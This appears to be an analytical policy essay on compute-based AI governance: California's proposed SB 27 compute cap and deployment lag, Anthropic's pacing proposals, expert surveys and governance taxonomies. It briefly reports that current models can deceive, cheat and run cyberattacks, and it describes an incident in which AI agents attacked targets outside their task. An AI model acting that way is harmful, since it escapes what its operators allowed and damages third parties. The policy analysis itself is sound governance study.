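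From April 1, 2027, these companies could spend no more than a certain percentage of their compute on frontier AI research and development. They would also face a deployment lag for each model above 10^25 FLOP, starting when the model's parameters last changed. During the lag, a company could train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or the model's output to materially improve the company's architectures or training processes.

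The bill leaves blank both the percentage and the length of the lag, which will determine most of the bill's effect. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a 60% cap would barely affect the company, while a 15% cap would force it to move about half of all its compute to other work.

California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. From July 2027 it could also slow AI progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* notes that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. This requirement protects companies from arbitrary limits but may make quarterly changes difficult.

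Companies would have to publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" on what their models can do, how they divide their compute, and what their employees say in surveys, including how much AI speeds up their work. This is far more than SB 53 requires. Independent verification would not be required until October 1, 2028.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, by seeking court orders and fines. The maximum fine for each violation would be $1 million a day or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The act leaves that percentage blank too. It would create no criminal penalties.

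SB 27 is only a proposal. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the legislature's session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, and the bill will need the signature of a new governor, Xavier Becerra. The April date looks optimistic because California statutes normally take effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house votes to treat them as urgent.

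### Gaps in the bill

Lifland and colleagues mainly object that the deployment lag does not apply to models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use a new small model for research while it waited to use its large ones. They think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for the small model to beat the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. If work with small models also falls outside the cap, the bill would achieve even less.

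How much the exemption matters depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose the best model a company may use for research is six months old and took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP could match it only if training had become three times as efficient in those six months, a rate of nine times a year. In its proposal, MIRI accepts an estimate of three times a year, and at that rate the exemption would leave a modest gap. But progress seems to have sped up since then, and the AI Futures Project expects it to speed up further. Removing the exemption also wouldn't affect start-ups, because the $1 billion test already excludes them, so the exemption seems to serve little purpose.

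The same threshold affects which companies the law covers. Lifland and colleagues read the law as counting only research on models above 10^25 FLOP toward the $1 billion, so a company whose models became more efficient might no longer be covered, even if it did just as much research. The limits also leave out research that start-ups do with a large developer's models, and they worry that the results could get back to that developer.

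Another problem is that SB 27 measures compute in operations but lets each developer choose how to count them. In the example of the 50,000 new chips, the developer would meet a 55% cap at one conversion ratio and exceed it at the other. A company with many kinds of chip has more choices than a company with one, so two companies doing the same amount of research could report different shares. The state could fix most of this by publishing a standard method and a table of conversion ratios, as the European Commission has done for counting training compute, though it would have to update the table as new chips appeared.

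Verification is a bigger problem because it starts 18 months after the cap. Until then, the Office of Emergency Services would have no power to audit and would rely on companies to report honestly whether they were obeying a limit that makes them lose their lead. Weak checks are enough for SB 53 because it mostly requires companies to publish documents, but a cap needs stronger ones because an honest company would fall behind a dishonest one.

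Lifland and colleagues also fear that the fines are too small. A company that spends billions on research might accept a fine of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year for a continuing violation. A fine set as a percentage of revenue could be much larger. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, even 0.1% would be $50 million a day.

Their worry that the bill comes too late is much more contestable, because it depends on when AI will surpass the best human AI researchers. One of the group expects this by about May 2027, and the others expect it later that year. If they are right, a cap that starts in April would barely precede the event it is meant to delay. If the transition is slower, there would be time to get the verification working first.

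### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has done more than anyone else in the industry to make pacing a mainstream proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

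Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. On this view, an extra year or two would be much more useful now. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits, and that they then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

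On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also adopted its own deployment lag. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on better models. It had already delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

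Fourteen days is short compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). In the invented example above, a two-week lag would delay the sixth model by about five weeks, while a three-month lag would delay it by nearly six months. The voluntary version is mainly useful as a trial, since Anthropic will find out what it loses by keeping a new model from its own researchers.

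### Objections to pacing

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Karpf's objection is a good one against voluntary pacing and any agreement the leading companies write among themselves. It applies less to SB 27, under which a public body would adjust the limits.

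Critics of AI regulation also often argue that such rules protect the largest companies from competition. Mowshowitz replies that SB 27 restricts only those companies and would put them at a disadvantage. That seems right for the limits themselves, which would let smaller rivals catch up. But a company spending just under $1 billion on research would have a strong reason to stay below that amount.

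Even some people who favor regulation dislike the cap. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee, supports other parts of SB 27 but is worried about using a fraction of compute as the measure. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues more broadly that nobody has settled what pacing means and that many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed. Leicht still expects governments to try pacing, and wants workable designs ready before they adopt a bad one. SB 27 is at least specific enough to criticize, but its main numbers are blank, so supporters and opponents may be imagining quite different laws.

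The most common strategic objection is that China would catch up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) replied that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This probably reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because Chinese developers also do their own research, which no California law would limit. A cap is milder than a stop, but a year's delay could still use up the American lead, which MIRI estimated at about six months.

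Pacing also postpones the benefits of the delayed models. Amodei, who believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly for this reason. A research compute cap would offset some of this loss. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, it more than doubles the compute available for serving customers, so more people could use existing models, including for medical research.

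## What surveyed experts recommend

Most published arguments about compute-based measures come from a fairly small group of researchers, companies and officials. Surveys also include other experts and ask everyone the same questions. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 experts rated 98 statements, ten of which concern training compute.

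Invitations to the survey went to 379 people: 268 from the AI expert network of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Respondents answered in September and October 2024. Among those who gave their sector, academia, government, business and civil society each accounted for 21% to 26%.

Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), so a mean of 1 corresponds to "somewhat agree". Every question was optional and some people dropped out partway through, so about 148 rated the statements on what kinds of threshold should exist, but only about 116 rated those on what should happen when a model exceeds one.

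### Whether to use compute at all

The statement that some thresholds should be defined by training compute got a mean score of only 0.28. Respondents disagreed about it more than about any other statement in the survey (standard deviation 0.97), so the low mean reflects division more than indifference. They were much more favorable to capability thresholds (1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and red lines (1.01). In this survey, a red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards the developer adds.

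Support for compute thresholds was higher when the statement named a purpose. The statement about using them to pick out systems for further scrutiny scored 0.68. This is odd, since anyone who wants that must also want some thresholds to be defined by compute. The wording probably explains most of the difference, because the first statement didn't specify what a compute threshold would be for. About ten fewer people answered the second statement, which could explain a little of it.

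Respondents agreed most clearly that compute alone should not be used to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risks (1.20). This doesn't show how many of them want compute thresholds, because Heim, who defends thresholds as a first filter, and Hooker, who doubts that they reduce risk, could both agree with that statement.

Respondents opposed having a single compute threshold (−0.53) but barely favored having at least two (0.24). Some of those who rejected a single threshold may have wanted none. These two statements drew the most "I don't know" answers in the survey, 12% and 14%. The survey therefore gives little guidance on whether the EU's two compute thresholds are better than the single one in the state laws.

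The answers on what makes a good threshold only partly favor compute. The statement with the highest mean in the survey was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and compute is easier to verify than capability or risk. Keeping thresholds up to date had nearly as high a mean (1.47), and fixed compute thresholds do badly on this. Respondents were also much less supportive of checking before training whether a system exceeds a threshold (0.46) than of checking before deployment (1.46). Early warning is one of compute's main advantages, so people who see little use for a check before training have less reason to want a compute threshold.

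### What should happen above a threshold

The survey asked what companies should do after exceeding each kind of threshold.

| Response | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify an independent public body | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Notify the government | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Assess risks further | 0.97 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Add safeguards | Not asked | 1.23 | Not asked |
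| Pause development and deployment | Not asked | 0.83, if adequate safeguards are impossible | 1.27 |

Support for notification rises as the evidence of danger gets more direct. This fits Heim and Koessler's argument that a crude measure should have light consequences. But the survey can't confirm the whole argument, because it included no question about whether companies should pause or add safeguards after exceeding a compute threshold.

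These statements are also conditional. Someone who opposes compute thresholds might still agree that, if a law sets one, companies above it should assess their models. The 0.97 for further assessment therefore isn't evidence of strong support for the threshold itself.

For all three kinds of threshold, respondents preferred notifying an independent body to notifying the government. The differences were small, and the survey blurred the distinction by giving the European Commission's AI Office as an example of an independent body.

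### Business and everyone else

Private-sector respondents were slightly against using compute to pick out systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents favored it (0.79). This is the largest gap between sectors that Schuett and colleagues report. The private-sector respondents may have opposed it because their companies would pay for the scrutiny, or because they know better than outsiders how loosely compute tracks capability, but the survey results don't show which explanation is right.

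The gap is also less certain than it looks. The comparison seems to cover only 12 people from the private sector and 33 from other sectors, because all five private-sector means are whole numbers divided by 12 and all five means for the other sectors are whole numbers divided by 33. The confidence interval printed for the gap, −0.148 to −0.43, doesn't contain the gap of −0.955. The first figure is presumably a misprint for −1.48, in which case the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 1.48 points.

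"Private sector" here covers more than frontier developers. The respondents who agreed to be named include people from IBM and PwC as well as Google and Microsoft.

### The public consultation

The OECD also ran an open consultation between July and October 2024, with six open-ended questions. It drew 45 participants, and two analysts sorted their comments by theme.

The most common argument for compute thresholds, made by 19 participants, was that compute is a proxy for capability that regulators can use before a model is developed or deployed. Twelve liked that compute is quantifiable. But 25 called it an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 worried that thresholds would go out of date. One participant warned that a threshold set too high would be "a decorative measure".

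Only three participants in the consultation thought compute thresholds were sufficient alone, and four strongly opposed them. Twenty-six wanted them to complement other thresholds. Support for the combined approach was clearer than in the survey, but the participants were self-selected, and many were already part of the debate. Heim and Hooker both took part, and the three publications that participants recommended most often were *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Heim and Koessler's paper, and Hooker's paper. The consultation is therefore better evidence of which arguments were circulating than of how many experts hold each view.

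The survey isn't fully independent of that literature either. Heim was among the respondents, and both Heim and Koessler gave feedback on the work.

### Surveys that compare many measures

Only surveys with a wider scope can show how experts rate compute-based measures against alternatives such as audits. The early ones date from 2023 and 2024, so they are best read as a record of what experts thought then.

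Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts about 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Fifty-one replied, in April and May 2023, about half of them from AI companies. The survey used the same scale of −2 to 2. The practices closest to the measures now under debate were:

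| Practice | Mean | Rank out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before training | 1.65 | 13 |
| Pause development after detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.61 | 16 |
| Increase the compute of the largest runs only gradually | 1.16 | 41 |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 1.06 | 43 |
| Treat internal use of a model like external release | 0.97 | 45 |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 0.90 | 46 |

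The two practices that depend directly on compute ranked near the bottom. The highest-rated practices were risk assessment before deployment (1.90), tests for dangerous capabilities (1.88) and outside audits of models (1.80). Respondents much preferred pausing in response to evidence of danger to growing slowly without such evidence.

Company employees generally agreed with the proposed practices more than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16. But academics agreed more with registering training runs, averaging 1.64 against 0.87 for employees. The difference on this item wasn't statistically significant, but excluding company employees would have raised the mean for registration from 1.06 to about 1.23.

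In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and discrimination. They approached 303 experts in AI safety and in the four risk areas, and 76 completed the survey, though only six of them worked in industry.

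Respondents also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together. Nearly two-thirds included outside audits before deployment. Uuk and colleagues used the ratings and the picks to identify eight priority measures, including audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and risk assessment before deployment. Registration of large training runs, the main compute-based measure on the list, was not among the eight.

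The written comments help explain why. Several experts thought registration could improve oversight and prevent surprises, but some added that it wouldn't reduce risk unless officials could act on what they learned. One worried about abuse of a "licence to compute" system. Others pointed out that discrimination and harm to democracy don't depend much on the size of a training run. Those were two of the four risks, and registration was never meant to address them, so it was at a disadvantage.

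The survey's instructions also put registration at a disadvantage. Respondents had to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. This assumption removes the practical problems with audits, such as the lack of standard tests and qualified auditors, but does little for registration, whose main attraction is that an ordinary regulator could manage it. Respondents asked what a new agency with a few dozen staff should do first might well have ranked registration higher.

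Uuk and colleagues also used compute to set the scope of their survey, which asked only about models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Supporters of a compute filter want to use a threshold in the same way, to determine which models the measures apply to, but the surveyed experts did not rate the threshold itself.

A third survey, the think tank Rethink Priorities' 2023 *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, asked about goals instead of measures. Rethink Priorities defined an intermediate goal as one more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. According to its *Publications* page, it sent the survey to 229 people it considered knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, which focuses on AI's effects on the far future. It shares its summary of the results only with people who request access, so there is no public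 ranking of compute-related goals to compare with the other two.

### Measures that the surveys left out

Neither the two surveys by Schuett and colleagues nor the one by Uuk and colleagues covered training permits, fixed caps on training compute, deployment lags or customer checks by cloud companies. The 2023 survey did include know-your-customer checks (1.35, 30th), but for users of powerful models rather than buyers of computing power.

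Respondents raised some of these ideas themselves when they could add suggestions. In 2023, one person proposed that companies consider caps on model size, and another proposed that they report their cluster sizes and training plans to each other. In 2024, suggestions included licensing models, monitoring data centers to prevent unpermitted training runs, and requiring a lag between training and release. That lag resembles the deployment lag in SB 27, but it would delay customers instead of the company's own researchers. These suggestions don't show how many experts supported each idea.

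Uuk and colleagues asked about one measure that loosely resembles a research compute cap. Companies would devote a significant fraction of their employees and computing resources to safety instead of capabilities. When 15 attendees of a June 2024 conference tried out an earlier list, this measure was among the five they rated highest, but it did not make the final eight. Experts objected that companies could game the distinction between safety and capabilities work. Dean and Larsen face the same difficulty in sorting a company's jobs.

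That earlier list also included a proposal to increase the compute of frontier training runs only in small steps, for example by no more than a factor of three at a time. Uuk and colleagues dropped it before the main survey, so the 76 experts couldn't choose it.

### Agreement and priority

In the 2023 survey, 78% of respondents agreed with registration of training runs and 10% disagreed. Registration ranked 43rd out of 50 practices because respondents agreed with almost all of them. The average practice had 85% support, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement.

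An agreement scale lets respondents support every proposal without choosing between them. A legislature has to choose, because each measure takes up time, staff and political support. The 2023 and 2025 surveys didn't have experts set priorities, for example by saying which measure should come first or which to drop if a law could include only three. A measure's mean score, whether 1.9 or 1.06, therefore doesn't establish how urgent it is.

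The ranks are also imprecise. The mean score for registration in 2023 had a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.77 to 1.35. The practices ranked 30th to 47th all have means within that range.

Uuk and colleagues asked experts to choose ten measures out of 27, which comes closer to measuring priority because including one measure means leaving another out. But the experts didn't rank their ten or consider what each would cost. Uuk and colleagues caution that an expert who thinks a measure would work doesn't necessarily want governments to adopt it.

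Experts may not be able to provide a ranking. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, researchers and others in two rounds in 2024. The first round asked respondents to rank issues in AI governance. Some found this difficult and considered many options equally important, so the second round had no ranking questions.

Schuett and colleagues suspected that vague wording raised agreement too, because the statements didn't specify how to carry out each practice. For example, the 2023 survey asked about training runs "above a certain size" without giving the size. An expert could want registration from 10^27 FLOP and oppose it from 10^25. The surveys therefore can't settle the argument between Anthropic and Sacks, which is almost entirely about where to set the threshold.

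For the same reasons, we can't compare means across surveys. The drop from a mean of 1.06 for registration in 2023 to 0.28 for the general statement on compute thresholds in 2024 doesn't show that support fell, because the second survey asked different people a different question.

Selection affects all of these results. The researchers chose whom to invite, partly from their own networks, and people who care about AI risk were probably more willing to answer a long questionnaire about it. Another 29 people started Uuk and colleagues' survey but didn't finish it. The responses are evidence of what many specialists in AI governance thought, but averaging them doesn't estimate what all AI experts think.

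### Wider views on governance and risk

Two studies used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can usually see one another's reasoning. Both are relevant to what compute-based measures should achieve, though neither compares the measures themselves.

The European study by Ojanen and colleagues found a consensus that whether AI regulation lasts will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its technical details or scope. If that is right, the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP may matter less than whether anyone checks the figures. The experts also tended to think the policies they most wanted, such as more citizen participation, were less likely to happen. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry, so the consensus is mostly among officials, academics and campaigners.

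The other study is much larger and more recent. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks over the next five years. If organizations and governments continued their existing practices, the experts expected the most severe harm from five sources: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They put the chance of a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%. With practical safeguards in place, they still put it above 10%.

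These percentages are averages of personal judgments, and the definition of catastrophe covers both a $100 billion loss and a million deaths, though the loss is far more likely. Still, the list gives some support to measures aimed at the most capable models, because these models are central to the first risk and important to the second and third. It gives much less reason to use compute-based measures against false information, which people can produce with small models.

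Concentration of power is a reason to limit the largest developers, but also a reason not to give governments detailed control over computing. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. However, Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures those bodies should adopt.

### Answers from before 2026

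All the surveys that asked about compute closed by October 2024, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began and before any of the three state laws existed. Their respondents didn't know about the Hugging Face break-in or Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models.

It's hard to say which way these events would move the results. The 14 consultation participants who expected compute thresholds to go out of date were largely right, which could lower support. But Anthropic responded to the same trend by proposing a lower threshold rather than giving up on compute. The break-in might also change minds about internal use. Treating internal use like external release ranked 45th in 2023, and SB 27 and the SAFE AI Act now both have provisions on internal use.

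Industry opinion may have changed most. In 2024, private-sector respondents leaned against using compute even to decide which models deserve a closer look. Less than two years later, many employees of leading AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. Only supporters sign a petition, so the signatures don't show what the average employee thinks, but they are a good reason not to treat the 2024 private-sector figure as current.

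## Placing the measures under governance goals

Experts in the 2024 survey were more favorable to compute thresholds when a statement named a purpose for them. Four terms make it easier to say what a rule is for:

- A goal is an outcome that policymakers want, such as AI systems that are safe to use.
- A subgoal is a narrower outcome that helps to reach a goal, such as officials knowing which powerful models companies are training.
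- A measure is an action that serves a subgoal, such as requiring notice of large training runs.
- A metric is a quantity that people can observe and compare, such as training compute in FLOP.

A compute threshold is a value of a metric and has no effect on its own. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as "a simple decision rule" that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The threshold determines whom a measure covers, so it serves the same goal as the measure.

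Three rules use the same threshold, 10^25 FLOP, but attach different consequences to it. In the EU, a developer whose model passes the threshold has to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. Under California's SB 27, a developer would have to keep such a model out of its own AI research for a time. Under the "Compute Pause Button" that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, nobody could train such a model. Someone could consistently think 10^25 FLOP is a sensible threshold for the EU's duties but far too low for a pause.

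Confusing a metric with a goal is misleading. Suppose a government wants fewer dangerous models and tracks the number trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A fall from 12 to 6 would look like success even if it happened because developers had learned to train equally capable models with a third of the compute. The danger would then be the same, and officials would know less about it.

### Choosing a threshold to fit a purpose

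In their report for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers choose a threshold that fits the purpose of the rule. A threshold can measure the developer (for example, its number of employees), the cost of building the model (including training compute), the model's test results, or its impact (for example, its number of users). A state that wants to protect start-ups might exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. It might test models for a dangerous ability to prevent misuse of that ability, or base the threshold on the number of users to limit large-scale disruption.

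Practical problems can rule out the measure that best matches a governance goal. A developer learns how many users a model has only after release, so a user count can't trigger a duty about how the developer chooses its training data. Outsiders also need a way to check the measurement. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule can fail when each company decides for itself whether the rule applies.

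California's legislature followed this advice only in part. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against generic tests of company size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential models. SB 53's revenue test suits the legislature's aim of sparing smaller companies, but it is a poor match for the aim of dealing with models that could cause a catastrophe. No single test is likely to suit both aims.

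### Glasser's proposed standard

Lawmakers who want to match measures to goals need a list of goals. *Creating a Standard for TAI Governance* (Gwyn Glasser, September 2025) proposes one, as a shared standard modeled on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale. Glasser argues that nobody has agreed on what success in governing such AI would look like, so every government has to reconcile a vast number of recommendations from scratch.

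To build a first version, Glasser listed every intervention recommended in about 50 overviews written by AI companies, governments, academics and civil society groups. Some interventions were much broader than others, so Glasser merged and split them until they were at a similar level of detail. Glasser then grouped them over three rounds by what each was designed to achieve, and refined the groups after six AI governance experts reviewed them.

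The result has three goals: developing the means to create safe TAI, ensuring that deployed TAI is safe, and making society resilient to disruption from it. Below these are nine subgoals:

1. Develop the technical means to create safe AI.
2. Establish best practices for building safe AI.
3. Create regulatory visibility, meaning that governments know which powerful models developers are building, and with what resources.
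4. Increase government control of AI.
5. Secure AI from bad actors.
6. Give frontier developers incentives to make their AI safe.
7. Prepare society to withstand disruption.
8. Prepare society to withstand a catastrophe.
9. Take cross-cutting measures that support several goals at once.

Two of these are not really outcomes. The ninth is a category for measures that fit in several places. The fourth is a means, since government control makes AI safer only if the government uses it well.

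Arrows in Glasser's diagram connect elements where one significantly affects another's success. For example, developers need the technical means to make AI safe before anyone can establish best practices for doing so. An arrow like this helps people decide what order to do the work in, but it doesn't show which element matters more.

The standard groups measures without ranking them, and the numbers from 1 to 9 are labels. A government could use the list to find several ways of getting regulatory visibility, but not to decide which to adopt first or whether visibility is more urgent than safety research. Glasser hopes the standard will help governments set priorities and proposes, as a next step, mapping how the interventions depend on one another.

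### Where compute-based measures fit

Glasser sorts interventions in the diagram and doesn't discuss individual compute-based measures in the text. All but the last row of the table below are therefore inferred from the wording of the subgoals and from how each measure works, and the diagram may group some measures differently. The main placement in the last row comes from Glasser's reply to a reader's comment.

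| Measure | Main subgoal | Also serves | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | None of its own | Whatever the attached duty serves | It only selects who has the duty |
| Notice of a training run | 3, visibility | 5, bad actors | Officials learn of the run and can ask early about protection against theft |
| Customer check | 3, visibility | 5, bad actors | Suppliers learn who uses large amounts of compute and can refuse some customers |
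| Training permit | 4, government control | 2, best practices; 5, bad actors | Officials can refuse a run, or demand safety evidence and security first |
| Training cap | 4, government control | 1, technical means | The state prohibits larger runs, which gives safety researchers more time |
| Research compute cap | 4, government control | 1, technical means; 7, disruption | The state limits capability research, which frees chips for safety work and gives society time to adapt |
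| Chip register | 3, visibility | 5, bad actors | Officials know who should have each chip and can detect smuggling |
| Export controls | 5, bad actors | 4, government control | The state keeps chips from buyers it distrusts |
| Limits built into chips | 4, government control | 5, bad actors | The hardware prevents unapproved runs, whoever has the chips |
| International agreement | 5, bad actors (Glasser) | 4, government control | AI built in other countries affects a country's own security |

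"Chip controls" takes up three rows because the term covers measures with different purposes. A country could have strict export controls and still know very little about what its own developers are training.

None of the nine subgoals in the table is about the pace of AI development, although training caps, research compute caps, deployment lags and pauses are all mainly meant to gain time. The table places them under government control, which describes who makes the decision but not its purpose. The omission is understandable, since most detailed pacing proposals date from 2026. A tenth subgoal, such as "keep AI progress slow enough for safety work to keep up", would describe these measures much better.

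The strictest proposals for international agreements also fit awkwardly under "bad actors". MIRI wants a worldwide halt because it thinks superintelligence would be dangerous no matter who built it, including careful developers with good intentions.

### Measures that serve two subgoals

When a measure serves two subgoals, its design often determines which it serves well. Customer checks are an example. Egan and Heim argue that overseeing compute could help the US government identify emerging risks earlier, which is a visibility goal, and they also want to address proliferation and security. For visibility, a check should cover every very large customer, including well-known American laboratories, and the supplier only has to report what it finds. To stop bad actors, suppliers must be able to refuse service, and they probably need to check smaller customers too.

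The US proposal of January 2024, which covered only foreign customers, might have helped against bad actors but would have added little visibility into frontier development. A lawmaker who saw "customer checks" on a list of existing measures could easily assume that both subgoals had been met.

Permits vary in a similar way. *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a catalogue of governance ideas, describes licenses that a regulator could require for organizations or for specific training runs. A license for an organization would mostly enforce good general practice, such as strong security and competent testing. A license for a run lets officials decide on one model, so it belongs more clearly under government control. Either kind could also give developers an incentive to work on safety, if they believed the regulator would refuse a weak application.

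The research compute cap is the hardest measure to place. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, most of the compute it takes from capabilities research goes to serving customers, although its supporters hope it will leave more for safety. The cap therefore does little to advance the technical means to create safe AI unless the law also sets a minimum share for safety, as SB 27 would allow the state to do. Its effect on disruption is also mixed, because new models would arrive later but more people could use the existing ones.

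A measure can also advance one subgoal at the expense of another. Sastry and colleagues warn that required reporting could undermine its own purpose, because a regulator's files would attract spies. Even an employee who left the regulator for a company could take valuable knowledge of how rivals improve their models. The table records only each measure's benefits, so it makes a notice of a training run look safer than it is.

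### Sorting by what governments can do with compute

Sastry and colleagues sort compute policies by three capacities the policies can give a government. Visibility is the ability to understand who develops and uses AI, and how. Allocation is the ability to influence AI development by changing who gets compute and for which projects. Enforcement is the ability to prevent or respond to rule violations.

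A chip register and reporting by developers and cloud companies fall under visibility. Limits on how many chips can connect to each other fall under enforcement. Sastry and colleagues arrived at the three categories by trial and error and knew of no standard alternative. They acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, a government that withholds chips from a company that broke the rules is using allocation to enforce them.

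Pacing fits under allocation in this scheme, because allocation includes changing the overall speed of AI progress. One idea in that category is a compute reserve. Governments would buy most or all of the newest AI chips at market prices and decide, perhaps every six months, how many to release. If progress seemed too fast, the reserve might fill only half of each order and keep the remaining chips until the next review. It could slow development without inspecting training runs, though it would give its managers enormous power over the industry.

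Sorting measures by capacity shows what a government could do with compute. Its weakness is that a capacity can serve almost any goal, including authoritarian ones, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge, so someone still has to decide what the government should do.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) uses a related scheme for 20 hardware mechanisms. Monitoring detects what people are using compute for, verification proves their claims of compliance, and enforcement constrains or penalizes violations. Customer checks count as monitoring. *Beyond Training* applies the same three functions to inference, which existing compute rules were not designed to cover.

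A separate category for verification is useful because a government can receive many reports without being able to check any of them. Ansari finds that none of the approaches taken by the EU, the UK and Biden's executive order established an independent technical way to verify developers' compute figures. In Glasser's scheme, reported and verified figures would both count as regulatory visibility, so a government could believe it had achieved that subgoal when it had only collected unverified figures.

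### Sorting by what a regulator does

ARI, the advocacy group that criticized SB 53 as a model for federal law, published its own plan in August 2026. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) gives a federal regulator three functions:

- Standards: the government sets minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks.
- Assurance: the government examines whether each framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it.
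- Transparency: developers send the government confidential reports every quarter on how far they have automated their AI research.

Compute appears in two places in the plan, though it is not one of the functions. The law would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Developers would also have to disclose in a quarterly report the share of compute that goes to autonomous research by AI systems, but the plan sets no limit on that compute.

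ARI separates purpose, scope and metric more cleanly than any of the other schemes. It expects compute to become a worse proxy for capability as algorithms improve, and wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities. Because the metric is separate, the regulator could make that change without rewriting the standards, the examinations or the reports.

### Sorting by type of control

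The largest scheme comes from MIT. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 mitigations, or actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk, from 13 documents. They considered sorting them by risk, actor and stage of risk management, among other ways. They settled on four types of control with 23 subcategories, which covered all but 16 of the mitigations.

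| Type of control | Mitigations | Share of all 831 |
|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% |

These numbers measure how often the documents mention something, and Saeri and colleagues caution that frequency doesn't necessarily reflect importance. Two long documents, from the US standards agency and a British government department, supply 45% of the list, so the list depends heavily on how finely those two divide their advice. The taxonomy doesn't assess how well the mitigations work or what they cost.

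*The AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public version of the scheme, puts reporting a large training run under risk disclosure and disclosing compute resources under system documentation. Both give outsiders information about how much compute a developer uses. Separating them may suit a company that has different teams for the two tasks, but it is less helpful to a regulator looking for every way to get that information. The taxonomy also lists "KYC verification requirements" under access management, which covers who may use an AI system. A reader looking for customer checks by cloud companies would find a measure with the same name but a different purpose.

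### One measure in five schemes

The research compute cap shows how much the schemes differ. These placements are again inferences from the categories in each scheme.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Place of a research compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Glasser | Purpose | Government control, for lack of a subgoal about pace |
| Sastry and colleagues | What a government can do with compute | Allocation, as a way to change the pace of progress |
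| Ansari | Function of a mechanism | Enforcement for the limit, verification for the audit |
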